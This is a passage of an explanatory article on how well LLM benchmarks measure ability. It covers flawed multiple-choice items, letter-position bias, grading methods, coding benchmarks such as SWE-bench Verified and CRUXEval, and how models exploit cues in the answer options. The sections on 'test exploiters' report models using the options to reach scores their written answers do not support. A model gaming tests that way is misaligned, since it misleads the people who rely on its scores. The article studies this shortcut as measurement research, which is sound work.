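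Removing the questions with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first among the ten models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth. The new ranking correlated with the original at 0.927, compared with 0.986 when the same number of questions was removed at random. Removing questions that appear online or contain shortcuts left the order unchanged. Faulty questions seem to have little effect on whether a benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones, but they can change which of several closely matched models ranks first.

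### Adding distractors and rewriting questions

Adding distractors makes lucky guesses rarer. MMLU has four options per question and MMLU-Pro has ten, and ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. By the usual correction for guessing, a score of 79% with four options means that the models solved 72% of the questions and guessed on the rest. Solving 72% with ten options would give a score of about 75%, so fewer lucky guesses explain only about four points of the 16-point drop. MMLU-Pro also has a harder mix of questions and more tempting distractors.

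Language models wrote many of the new distractors, and some are faulty. Balepur and colleagues report that the share of questions with an implausible distractor rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the keyed answer is "zero" and a new distractor is "does not change". A model that solves this problem still has to guess which of the two correct options is marked correct.

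GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, shows the same trade-off. The share of questions with several right answers fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%. Balepur and colleagues also asked three language models to correct faulty TruthfulQA questions, giving them a list of each question's errors. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions contained a new error. Repairs evidently need repeated checking, some of it by people.

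### Correcting a preference for certain letters

Other repairs keep the questions but change how testers present or score them. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 now-outdated models. Llama 30B scored 53.1% on MMLU as published, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 ranged from 60.9% with the answer at D to 74.2% at C.

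They then separated the effect of the letters from that of the order. Scrambling the letters, so that the first option might be C, hardly changed GPT-3.5's bias on MMLU, but removing them nearly eliminated it. The bias evidently came more from the letters than from the order, although some other models were also biased toward certain positions.

The simplest correction is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders and average the probabilities. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four are enough if each option appears once beside each letter. This still quadruples the cost. Zheng and colleagues found a cheaper method, which assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's preference for that letter times its belief in the text beside it:

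1. Take a small sample, for instance 5% of the questions, and ask each one in all four rotated orders.
2. For each letter, average the logarithms of its probabilities. Every text has appeared beside every letter, so the model's beliefs about the texts cancel out and only the preference for letters remains.
3. On the other questions, divide each letter's probability by the model's preference for it.

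Suppose a model's preferences for the letters A, B, C and D are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and on some question it gives them probabilities of 0.36, 0.34, 0.20 and 0.10. It would pick A, but dividing each probability by the preference for that letter gives 0.90, 1.36, 1.00 and 0.67, so the corrected choice is B. The method doesn't need an answer key, and it usually raised accuracy somewhat.

Moving the correct answer had much less effect on the scores of the largest, more recent models that Nalbandyan and colleagues tested. But a model that picks the same answer in every order may still not know why the others are wrong. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly in every order, then asked the model about each option separately. GPT-4o rejected 73.0% of the wrong options, and Llama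 3 70B rejected only 41.7%. Shuffling the options removes a source of error from the score, but the model is still comparing options, so the score doesn't show whether it would recognize a wrong answer presented alone.

### Reading the answer the model writes

A preference for certain answer letters can also come from the scoring method. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked four small chat models to answer with a single letter and scored the replies in two ways. One method took the most probable letter at the start of the reply, and the other used a small model trained to identify the answer given in the reply.

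| Model | MMLU score from letter probabilities | MMLU score from the written answer | Answers that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 30.2% | 50.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |

Gemma 7B appeared barely better than guessing when scored by its first token, although its written answers were right half the time. For the two models whose written and first-token answers differed more than half the time, the written answers were also less biased toward particular letters than the first-token probabilities, even after those were corrected using Zheng and colleagues' method. These models are now old, but scoring a chat model by its first token can still misrepresent its answers.

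Extracting a model's choice from a written reply introduces errors of its own. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared extraction methods with human readers on replies from models with one to eight billion parameters. Software that searches for a fixed pattern missed correct answers in free text, so the models scored too low. Using a language model to find the answer worked better, but it also made systematic mistakes. Requiring a strict format makes extraction easier but leaves the model less room to reason. A tester can check for such errors by reading a sample of the replies marked wrong.

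*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (2026) proposes a different repair for probability scoring, based on how much the question changes the model's probabilities for the options. The repair aims to give less credit for answers the model would have favored without seeing the question.

### What "none of the above" measures

Adding "none of the above" is meant to stop test-takers from picking whichever option looks best. Bao and colleagues had found earlier that GPT-4 did very badly on LogiQA when a similar option was correct. Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on questions from across MMLU that they judged suitable for the change. Average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0% when "none of the above" replaced the right answer, and to 67.4% when it replaced a wrong one. The often-quoted fall from 63.2% to 28.5% is for one small model, Llama 3 8B, in their training experiment.

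The fall could mean that models can't recognize when every listed answer is wrong. It could also mean that they treat "none of the above" as an unlikely answer, which it usually is, since only about 2.5% of MMLU questions offer it. In an earlier study that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score also fell, from 61.4% to 41.8%, when "none of the above" was the correct answer.

Further training on such questions raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was right, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when the phrase was a distractor. Part of the gain therefore came from the model choosing the phrase more readily. Accuracy averaged over both cases still rose from 46.3% to 56.2%, which suggests that unfamiliarity with such questions caused some of the original errors.

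Simple sums give clearer evidence about the format. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models addition problems with two wrong answers and told them to reply only with A or B. GPT-4o solved every sum when the right answer was listed, but it never objected when both answers were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected 0.1% of the time, but 99% of the time when the prompt warned that the right answer might be missing. Letting models reason before answering also helped considerably in a smaller test. People showed a similar tendency to follow the instruction. The models could add, so their failures came from obeying the format, not from weak arithmetic. That obedience would still be a problem in an assistant that has to question bad requests.

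Unfamiliarity and obedience don't explain everything, though. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* reports that GPT-4o chose "none of the above" 60.3% of the time when that was right, on questions it had answered correctly in every order of the options. Examples in which "none of the above" was correct raised this only to 68.6%. Tam and colleagues also found that accuracy fell least in mathematics and most in subjects such as business ethics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and see that it isn't listed, but in business ethics it has to judge each option. If it relies on comparing them, it has little basis for rejecting the rest once the best one is removed. Some of the questions may also be flawed, because GPT-4o judged which ones were suitable and agreed with people on only 72.4% of a sample of 200.

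Questions with "none of the above" as the right answer separated strong from weak models better than the original questions did, so the option has some value as a repair. To use it fairly, testers should tell models that it can be correct and let them reason before they answer. It should also be right about as often as any other option, so that a model gains nothing by always choosing or always avoiding it.

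## The case for testing software ability by having models write software

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber defend multiple choice for many purposes, but they advise anyone who wants to measure coding to set coding tasks. To fix a bug, a programmer has to find the code responsible, decide how it should behave, change it, and check that the change works without breaking anything else. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), a study of whether running code helps coding agents enough to justify doing it, lists nearly the same steps for an agent: understand the report, locate the code, write a patch (a set of edits) and perhaps run tests on it. An examiner who writes a question with one fixed answer has to do most of this work first, which leaves little of it for the model.

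### One bug in four forms

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces a small bug from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's kernS function, which turns text into a formula, crashed on "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it used a variable called kern before giving it a value. The function below is a much simpler, invented example of the same kind of fault. It should replace every space in a text with an underscore and report whether it replaced any.

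```python
def fill_spaces(text):
    if " " in text:
        mark = "_"
        text = text.replace(" ", mark)
    changed = mark in text
    return text, changed
```

Given "a b", it returns "a_b" and True. Given "ab", it skips the two indented lines, so mark has no value when the next line uses it, and the program crashes.

A multiple-choice question could show this function, mention the crash, and ask which edit repairs it:

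1. Reverse the "if" condition, so that the indented lines run when there is no space.
2. Set mark to "_" before the "if".
3. Set changed to False before the "if", and move the line that computes it into the indented part.
4. Delete the line that sets mark.

Option 3 is correct. Option 2 stops the crash, but the function would then report a replacement for "a_b", which contains no spaces. Seeing this takes some understanding of the code, but the examiner has already found the fault and written the repair.

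A predict-the-output question would give the function and an input and ask for the result. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of this kind, excludes examples that crash. A question built by its rules would therefore use an input such as "a b", and a model could answer it correctly without noticing the bug.

In the third form, the model gets only the function's name and a description of what the function should do, and writes the code. Software then runs the code on a few inputs. The model never sees the faulty version, so this form tests writing code but not repairing it.

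When the task is posed as a repository issue, the model gets all of SymPy's code and the user's report of the original bug. It has to find kernS, work out what kern is for, and stop the crash without changing how the function handles other inputs. Finding the function is easy here because the report names the module and quotes the failing line, but other reports give fewer clues.

| Part of the work | Multiple choice | Predict the output | Write the function | Repository issue |
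|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand existing code | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Find the fault | No | No | No | Yes |
| Decide what to change | Choose from four edits | No | No | Yes |
| Write code | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep other code working | Barely | No | No | Yes |
| Run the code to check it | No | No | If the tester provides tools | Yes |

Even a repository issue leaves out part of the work, because somebody has already noticed the bug and decided it is worth fixing. Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Software Engineering*, argue that shipping software also involves weighing the priorities and risks of the people who depend on it, a judgment they would leave to accountable humans.

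### How fixed-answer coding tests work

Manh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *CodeMMLU*, assembled nearly 20,000 multiple-choice questions about software. More than half test knowledge, such as the syntax of a programming language, and come from quiz websites and an archive of web pages. The others test skills, and Manh and colleagues made them from existing collections of code:

- Completion: choose the correct program for one of 163 problems from HumanEval.
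- Filling gaps: choose the missing piece of a solution, in 2,129 questions from the practice site LeetCode.
- Repair: choose the edit that fixes a bug, in 76 questions from QuixBugs, a set of small faulty programs.
- Execution: choose what happens when a program runs, in 6,006 questions from IBM's CodeNet.

Language models wrote the distractors for the first three kinds. Manh and colleagues ran each distractor to confirm that it worked as a program but passed fewer than half of the tests. Writers of law or history questions cannot mechanically check that a distractor is wrong.

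In the main results, o3-mini did best with 62.4%, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 61.7%, but some of the other figures are hard to believe. On the syntax questions, the small Mistral 7B scored 54.4%, above both Claude 3.7 Sonnet (52.8%) and GPT-4o (50.6%). GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model have identical scores in every column, which is probably a copying error. The grading may also have lowered the scores of models that explained their answers, because Manh and colleagues used a simple pattern search to find the chosen letter and counted any reply that didn't fit as unanswered. This might partly explain why DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 43.9% while the model it is based on scored 49.1%. Manh and colleagues attribute the drop to too much reasoning about simple questions.

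Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, also started from HumanEval but thought whole programs would be far too long as answer options, so they took inputs and expected outputs from the unit tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, a set of 974 beginner-level Python tasks. Each question in the resulting set, PythonIO, shows a program and an input and asks for the output. The distractors are wrong outputs that other models had predicted. Llama 3 70B Instruct did best, with 70.1% on the 1,684 test questions.

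"Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators" converted GSM8K to multiple choice and found that models' scores on the two versions correlated 0.86 on average. The paper claims no such correlation for PythonIO, because predicting what a program does is a different capability from writing one, and it warns that PythonIO scores aren't directly comparable with those on HumanEval and MBPP.

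CRUXEval consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines and gives the model no answer options. Code Llama 34B wrote the functions, and Gu and colleagues filtered them so that a good programmer could work through each in about a minute. In one task, the model predicts a function's output for a given input, and in the other it supplies an input that produces a given output. Any input that works is correct, and software checks it by running the function.

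One of the functions removes every "a" from the end of a text, and then every "e". Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because the text ends in "e", so the first step removes nothing and the second removes only the "e"s. GPT-4 answered "xxxx", as if the steps came in the opposite order. Overall, GPT-4 predicted 63% of outputs and 67% of inputs correctly, or 81% and 75% when it reasoned first. Newer models have nearly solved the output task. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on records of running programs, gives a score of about 94% with reasoning.

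### How HumanEval and SWE-bench grade written code

Because correct programs can differ widely, HumanEval runs the model's function instead of comparing it with a reference solution. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), problems have an average of 7.7 unit tests, and the function has to pass all of a problem's tests.

A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. HumanEval results therefore come as pass@k, which *daVinci-LLM* (2026) defines as the probability that at least one of k attempts passes every test. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

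pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@5 is 83%. The pass@5 figure is only useful to someone who can tell which of the five programs are correct.

SWE-bench applies the same principle to real projects. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems. For every task, the project's developers have already fixed the issue and written tests for the fix. The evaluation works as follows:

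1. The agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository (the project's complete code) from before the fix. It doesn't see the developers' solution or their tests.
2. The agent explores the code, edits files and submits a patch. In Meta's set-up for *CWM*, for example, the model could run commands and edit or create files over as many as 128 turns.
3. Software applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository and runs two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they show whether the problem is gone. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after, so they show whether the patch has broken something else.
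4. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

For the SymPy bug, the fail-to-pass test checks that kernS now turns "(2*x)/(x-1)" into the right formula. The agent may repair the function in any way that achieves this, although tests are sometimes too weak to catch a bad patch.

Tests can also reject good patches. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user asked why a function ignored its "copy" setting. To pass, a patch had to produce a warning in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

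To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings on each question and dropped every task with a 2 or 3 on either, along with tasks that had other major flaws. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, including some good ones, as OpenAI acknowledges. From the roughly 540 that remained, OpenAI selected 500 for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many as possible of those that would take a developer over an hour and drawing the rest at random.

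The selection made the benchmark fairer, but also easier. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the easier mix can't explain the whole increase. In the title of a February 2026 article, OpenAI says that Verified "no longer measures frontier coding capabilities" (cited in *DARE*, a 2026 study of task difficulty).

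### Comparing answers with written code

CodeMMLU's completion questions use the same problems as HumanEval, so the two can be compared directly. Manh and colleagues placed the correct program at A, B, C and D in turn. The table shows how often five of the models wrote a correct program and how often they picked one.

| Model | Wrote a correct program | Picked it, worst to best position | Picked it, average |
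|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 70.1–80.5% | 75.0% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 72.0% | 6.1–90.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.4% | 43.3–54.9% | 49.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B Python | 40.5% | 0.0–90.2% | 26.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.2% | 22.6–74.4% | 58.1% |

Multiple choice usually inflates scores, but here GPT-4o wrote correct programs more often than it recognized them. One explanation comes from Chandak and colleagues, who point out that writing an answer can be easier than picking one when many answers are correct, as they are for a programming problem. The model can write the program in whatever way it finds easiest, but to choose one it has to follow four unfamiliar programs, some of them nearly right. Manh and colleagues suspect that HumanEval's solutions have leaked into training data, which would inflate the writing score. But a leak should have helped with picking too, because the correct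 options are those same published solutions.

Manh and colleagues tested ten older models, including Phind-CodeLlama, CodeLlama 7B Python and Mixtral, on both writing code and picking the correct answer, with results for every answer position. The rank correlation between writing scores and average picking scores is only 0.20. Most of the disagreement comes from Mixtral, which ranked last at writing and first at picking, and the correlation rises to 0.65 without it. Across 24 models, scores on the whole of CodeMMLU have a rank correlation of 0.48 with HumanEval scores. DeepSeek Coder 33B Instruct scored 79.3% on HumanEval but came second to last on CodeMMLU, while Yi-1.5 34B Chat came last on HumanEval and seventh on CodeMMLU. This comparison isolates the effect of format less well, because most of CodeMMLU covers different material and the pattern search may have extracted the wrong answer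 from some replies.

A correlation of 0.48 is weak for two tests of the same ability, but tests of code generation don't always correlate strongly with each other either. *DevBench* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.74 between six categories of coding task, across nine models and six programming languages. The *CWM* report gives another example, with scores for models that answered without reasoning. HumanEval-Plus is HumanEval with more tests.

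| Model | HumanEval-Plus (writing) | MBPP (writing) | CRUXEval (predicting outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 75.0% | 73.4% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.1% | 78.2% | 72.5% |
| CWM, partly trained | 68.3% | 67.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66.3% | 73.6% | 67.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.9% | 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.8% | 68.4% | 60.0% |

Output prediction ranks these six models almost exactly as HumanEval-Plus does (a rank correlation of 0.94). The correlation between HumanEval-Plus and MBPP, which both have models write code, is only 0.43. The partly trained CWM is second at predicting outputs but last on MBPP. Six models, two of them versions of the same one, are too few for firm conclusions, but the results show that coding tests can disagree for reasons other than answer format.

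*CoCoNUT* (Beger and Dutta, 2025) tests whether models can list, in order, the lines that Python executes when it runs a HumanEval solution. GPT-4o led Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HumanEval, but it traced every test correctly for only 21.2% of the problems, compared with 47.0% for Gemini and 41.0% for Claude. Some of GPT-4o's errors violated the required format, for example by including lines that the instructions had excluded.

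Beger and Dutta also checked whether the problems that Llama 3.1 70B found hard to write were hard for it to trace. The correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.06. The model failed to write about 20% of all the programs and about 20% of those it couldn't trace, as one would expect if the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated. But four-fifths of the programs passed every test, so there was little variation in the writing results for tracing to correlate with.

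*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes the most telling result, from an experiment in which Meta added records of running Python programs to the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model's score for predicting outputs on CRUXEval rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training, it solved 18.4% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.6% for the version without the records. By Cronbach and Meehl's standard for coaching, a gain this narrow is a sign of poor validity. A larger model might have benefited more from the same training, but the experiment shows that a developer can greatly raise one score without affecting the other. That would have been harder to do with the students whose computer science exam results showed a single ability behind both formats.

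### What fixed-answer questions can still contribute

Running real projects brings problems that written questions don't have. OpenAI found that SWE-bench's software environments are sometimes hard to set up reliably, so tests can fail regardless of what the agent does. The results in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cover only the 484 of 500 tasks that Epoch AI could validate on its own systems.

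*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found faults in the program that reads the test results. For example, it couldn't handle results that ran over two lines, and it sometimes mistook a comment for the name of a test. These errors affected the records of 271 of the 500 tasks in Verified. After repairing the program, Yu and colleagues found 79 faulty patches that it had passed. A multiple-choice test avoids these errors and is much faster. On the same machine, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues needed seven hours to test a model on the written version of GSM8K and 13 minutes on the multiple-choice version. However, the strange results on CodeMMLU suggest that fixed answers don't guarantee correct grading.

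Another argument for fixed answers is that they test the model by itself. A SWE-bench score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. OpenAI notes that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in an easier subset with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. SWE-bench partly addresses this with a separate "Bash Only" comparison, which is meant to evaluate the language models directly. Even so, a failed task doesn't show whether the model misread the code, chose a bad fix or made a mistake in writing the fix.

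*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* tests how well models can predict a program's behavior by reading its code, without any tools. It uses 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the final output correctly for 93.0% of the shorter runs but 77.0% of the longer ones. When asked for the values of certain variables partway through a long run, it was right 65.5% of the time. Across all models, switching a Python program from the short input to the long one turned 528 correct answers wrong and 147 wrong answers right. The longer inputs also changed the values and the path through the program, so length may not be the cause. An agent that can run the program doesn't need to make such predictions, but the errors show a limit on what the model can work out by reading.

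Testing the parts of a task separately can also show where a failure began. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), models explained how they would solve 83 competition problems before writing the code, and another model judged the explanations. For every model tested, passing correlated most strongly and consistently with whether the overall idea was correct. Many failures evidently began before the model wrote any code, which supports testing understanding separately, although the study used explanations rather than fixed-answer questions.

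CRUXEval provides the best evidence that a fixed-answer test can reveal something a writing test misses. WizardCoder 34B is a version of Code Llama 34B trained further on material from stronger models. This training raised its HumanEval score from 53.7% to 73.2%, but it did not do significantly better than Code Llama on CRUXEval. Phi-1, a very small model, beat most of the larger ones on HumanEval but was among the worst on CRUXEval. For models without this kind of training, the two scores tended to rise together. Gu and colleagues suggest that the specially trained models had learned to write short functions without learning other skills in reasoning about code. Judging these models' general programming ability by their HumanEval scores would therefore have overestimated it, even though they had written every program themselves.

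## Do models solve the problem or work from the options?

CRUXEval could expose gaps in these models' understanding partly because it offers no options, so a model has to work out the answer from the problem. When there are options, a model may instead pick one because it is longer than the others, rule options out until one is left, or work backward from each. The simplest check is to hide the question and measure choices-only accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right from the options alone. If that share is higher than chance, the options contain clues to the answer. It is harder to establish whether models rely on those clues when they can also read the question.

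### What a classifier can learn from the options

Chandak and colleagues measured how much the options alone reveal about the answer by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. If a benchmark came with training questions, they used the options from those. Otherwise they trained on a random half of the test and measured accuracy on the other half. The last column shows their results after the usual correction for guessing.

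| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Trained on options alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Some of the highest scores come from benchmarks that were meant to fix earlier ones. Models that are simply prompted with the options do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better. Its corrected score was also nearly twice as high on MMLU-Pro as on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has more distractors. In the original TruthfulQA, the correct option was often the odd one out. The second version has only one distractor per question, but the classifier still picked the correct option 83% of the time.

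Some of the cues are easy to see. One biology question in MMLU-Pro asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. The correct option lists six components, and each of the nine distractors lists three or fewer.

These results show that a classifier can separate right answers from wrong ones without the question, but not that a model does this when it has the question. If the correct option in a test were always the longest, a classifier that had learned this would score 100%, but so would a model that worked out every answer without considering length. The classifier also learned the habits of each benchmark's writers from many labeled examples, which a model taking the test normally lacks. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues make the same distinction between what is possible from the options and what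 models do. They treat their figures as a lower bound on how many questions someone could answer from the options, since a better classifier might find more cues, although the uncorrected figures also include lucky guesses.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether such cues affect rankings when models see both the question and the options. They built pairs of questions that share two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", with a different option correct for each question. A model that ignores the questions can score no better than 50% on these pairs. The researchers searched 7,611 commonsense questions for pairs in which each question's correct answer meant the same as one of the other's distractors, and found 820 questions that qualified.

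The 12 models they tested, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, often did better than guessing on the original questions when shown only the options. But when the models were shown the questions too, their ranking on the pairs was almost the same as on the originals (a Kendall's τ of 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of worked examples in the prompt). A model that owed its high rank to giveaways would have ranked lower on the pairs. But the ranking would also have stayed the same if all 12 models had relied on giveaways to the same extent, so this is better evidence about which models rank highest than about how any of them found the answers.

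### Five ways to arrange question, reasoning and options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared accuracy with and without options for 27 models on 15 benchmarks, among them MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond. They used five arrangements:

1. The model sees only the options, reasons, and picks one.
2. It sees the question and the options together, reasons, and picks one.
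3. It sees only the question, reasons, and writes its own answer.
4. It reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and picks one.
5. It gets a set of options in which "none of the above" has replaced one of them.

Their measure of exploitation compares the second arrangement with the third. If A_MC is a model's accuracy with the options in view, A_FT its accuracy when it writes its own answers, and k the number of options, then

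E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k.

E also equals A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]. The part in brackets is the expected score of a model that picks correctly whenever it could have written the answer and guesses blindly otherwise. If a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without them, blind guessing on the 40% it can't answer would add 10 points, for an expected score of 70%. E is then 0.90 − 0.70, or 0.20, which means that 20 correct picks in every 100 questions are due neither to the model's ability to write the answer nor to luck.

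Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and that the difference was even larger for reasoning models. This can't be true of every strong model, because OpenAI's o3 answered 77.3% of the questions correctly without options, so its gap was at most 23 points. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so differences in their E mostly reflect how badly they do without them. This may be why the three reasoning models with the highest E all have fewer than 14 billion parameters.

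Cues in the options alone can explain only a small part of such gaps. The best model, Qwen3 32B, scored 13 points above guessing when it saw only the options. Most of the benefit must come from using the options together with the question, unless it comes from the grading. For example, a model can calculate a wrong answer and pick the nearest option. Reasoning models did this in about 23% of the cases where they answered correctly with options but incorrectly without them. The two smaller Gemma 3 models, which are not reasoning models, did it in more than 80% of such cases.

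In the "none of the above" test, that phrase replaced the correct answer in one out of every k questions and a random distractor in the others. This weakened the choices-only strategies. With only the options to work from, reasoning models' lead over the other models shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3, partly because they chose "none of the above" 56% of the time when it was right only 25% of the time. In their written reasoning, they often treated the test as a trick.

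When reasoning models also had the question, and could reason both before and after seeing the options, they were 2 to 15 percentage points less accurate with "none of the above" than with ordinary options. DeepSeek R1 70B chose "none of the above" in 58% of the cases where it was the correct answer and 6% of those where it was not. Raman and colleagues say that most reasoning models were similarly selective, but in their data QwQ 32B chose it about equally often whether it was correct (36%) or not (37%).

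They also compared choices-only accuracy on MMLU and MMLU-Pro after correcting for guessing. Nearly all the non-reasoning models scored lower on MMLU-Pro, the opposite of what Chandak and colleagues found with their trained classifier. The two results are compatible because MMLU-Pro's added distractors seem to contain regularities that a classifier can learn from examples but that most models don't pick up on their own. Reasoning models still scored higher from the options alone on MMLU-Pro than non-reasoning models did on MMLU, so harder distractors don't stop models from using the options to find the answer.

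Raman and colleagues' most useful conclusion for testers is that multiple choice remains a good proxy for written answers if models do all their reasoning before they see the options. When models could reason with the options in view, all but one in this comparison gained something beyond what they got from the options alone. But the recommended order is hard to enforce on the models that matter most, because a reasoning model starts reasoning again as soon as it sees the options. Among the reasoning models, the researchers could turn off reasoning after showing the options only in Qwen3.

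Models can also make mistakes in the separate step of picking an option. Qwen2.5 32B wrote a correct answer and then picked a wrong option 67.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Llama 3 8B. Raman and colleagues therefore counted a question as solved if either the written answer or the pick was right. Their conclusion concerns written answers to the same exam questions, a task much closer to multiple choice than fixing a bug in a large project is.

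### How much of the gap comes from strict grading

Raman and colleagues graded written answers with a short program instead of a second model. For numbers, the program rounds the reference answer to as many decimal places as the model gave and requires an exact match. If the reference is 2.89, it marks 2.887 wrong, though the same model would have no trouble picking 2.89 from a list. Raman and colleagues meant this rule to penalize false precision, but it also rejects answers that are more precise than the reference. This may explain some of the cases in which a model picked the option nearest to its "wrong" answer.

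Anything that isn't a plain number goes to software for comparing algebraic formulas. As published, the code would treat words as algebraic symbols, so "rainfall" would not match "rain".

The choice of questions probably widened the gap too, because a model can't be expected to write the one answer in the key if the question allows several. Raman and colleagues removed questions with phrases such as "which of the following", which left 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, and then removed those whose reference answers the program couldn't read. Chandak and colleagues screened the questions more strictly, first with a model and then with people, and their results imply that only about 28% of the full set is suitable for written answers.

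More lenient grading leaves a smaller gap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave frontier models GPQA-Diamond questions without the options and had a panel of five models compare their answers with the reference. No panel member graded its own answers. For the 11 models with results in both formats, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%. Under Raman and colleagues' formula, a model that can write 51% of the answers should score about 63% with four options, so E is only 0.03 on average. For the best scores it is about 0.08. These figures may be too high, since the test seems to have included questions that can't be answered without the options.

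In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots answered 150 questions about the news, both with five answer options and with none. GPT-5's scores in the two formats differed by about 15%. Changing the grader changed this gap by no more than 4% for any chatbot, and the six chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats.

The gap is larger for calculations. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared the options that frontier models picked with the answers they computed by running code. After questions with faulty keys were removed, the chance-corrected gap was still 12 to 27 points. On the same scale, the worked example with an E of 0.20 has a gap of 27 points. The options helped because a model would often reach the same wrong value in both formats and then, in the multiple-choice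 format, select the nearest option, sometimes writing that its result wasn't listed. On some questions that required several quantities, a model could also pick the right letter even though its code got one of them wrong.

The models and questions differ too much between these studies to say exactly how many of the 30 to 40 points are due to grading. But an E of 0.03 to 0.08 on GPQA-Diamond suggests that strict grading and unsuitable questions account for many of them. The calculation problems are the best evidence that seeing the options still gives models a real advantage. That advantage is misleading because an engineer who gets a wrong number from a model has no list of options to correct it.

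### What models write when the question is hidden

A high score from the answer options alone is less worrying if a model earns it with knowledge instead of superficial cues. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, examined what models write before they answer to tell which they were using. They ran 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without the question shown, and with and without reasoning. When given only the options, all the models beat guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

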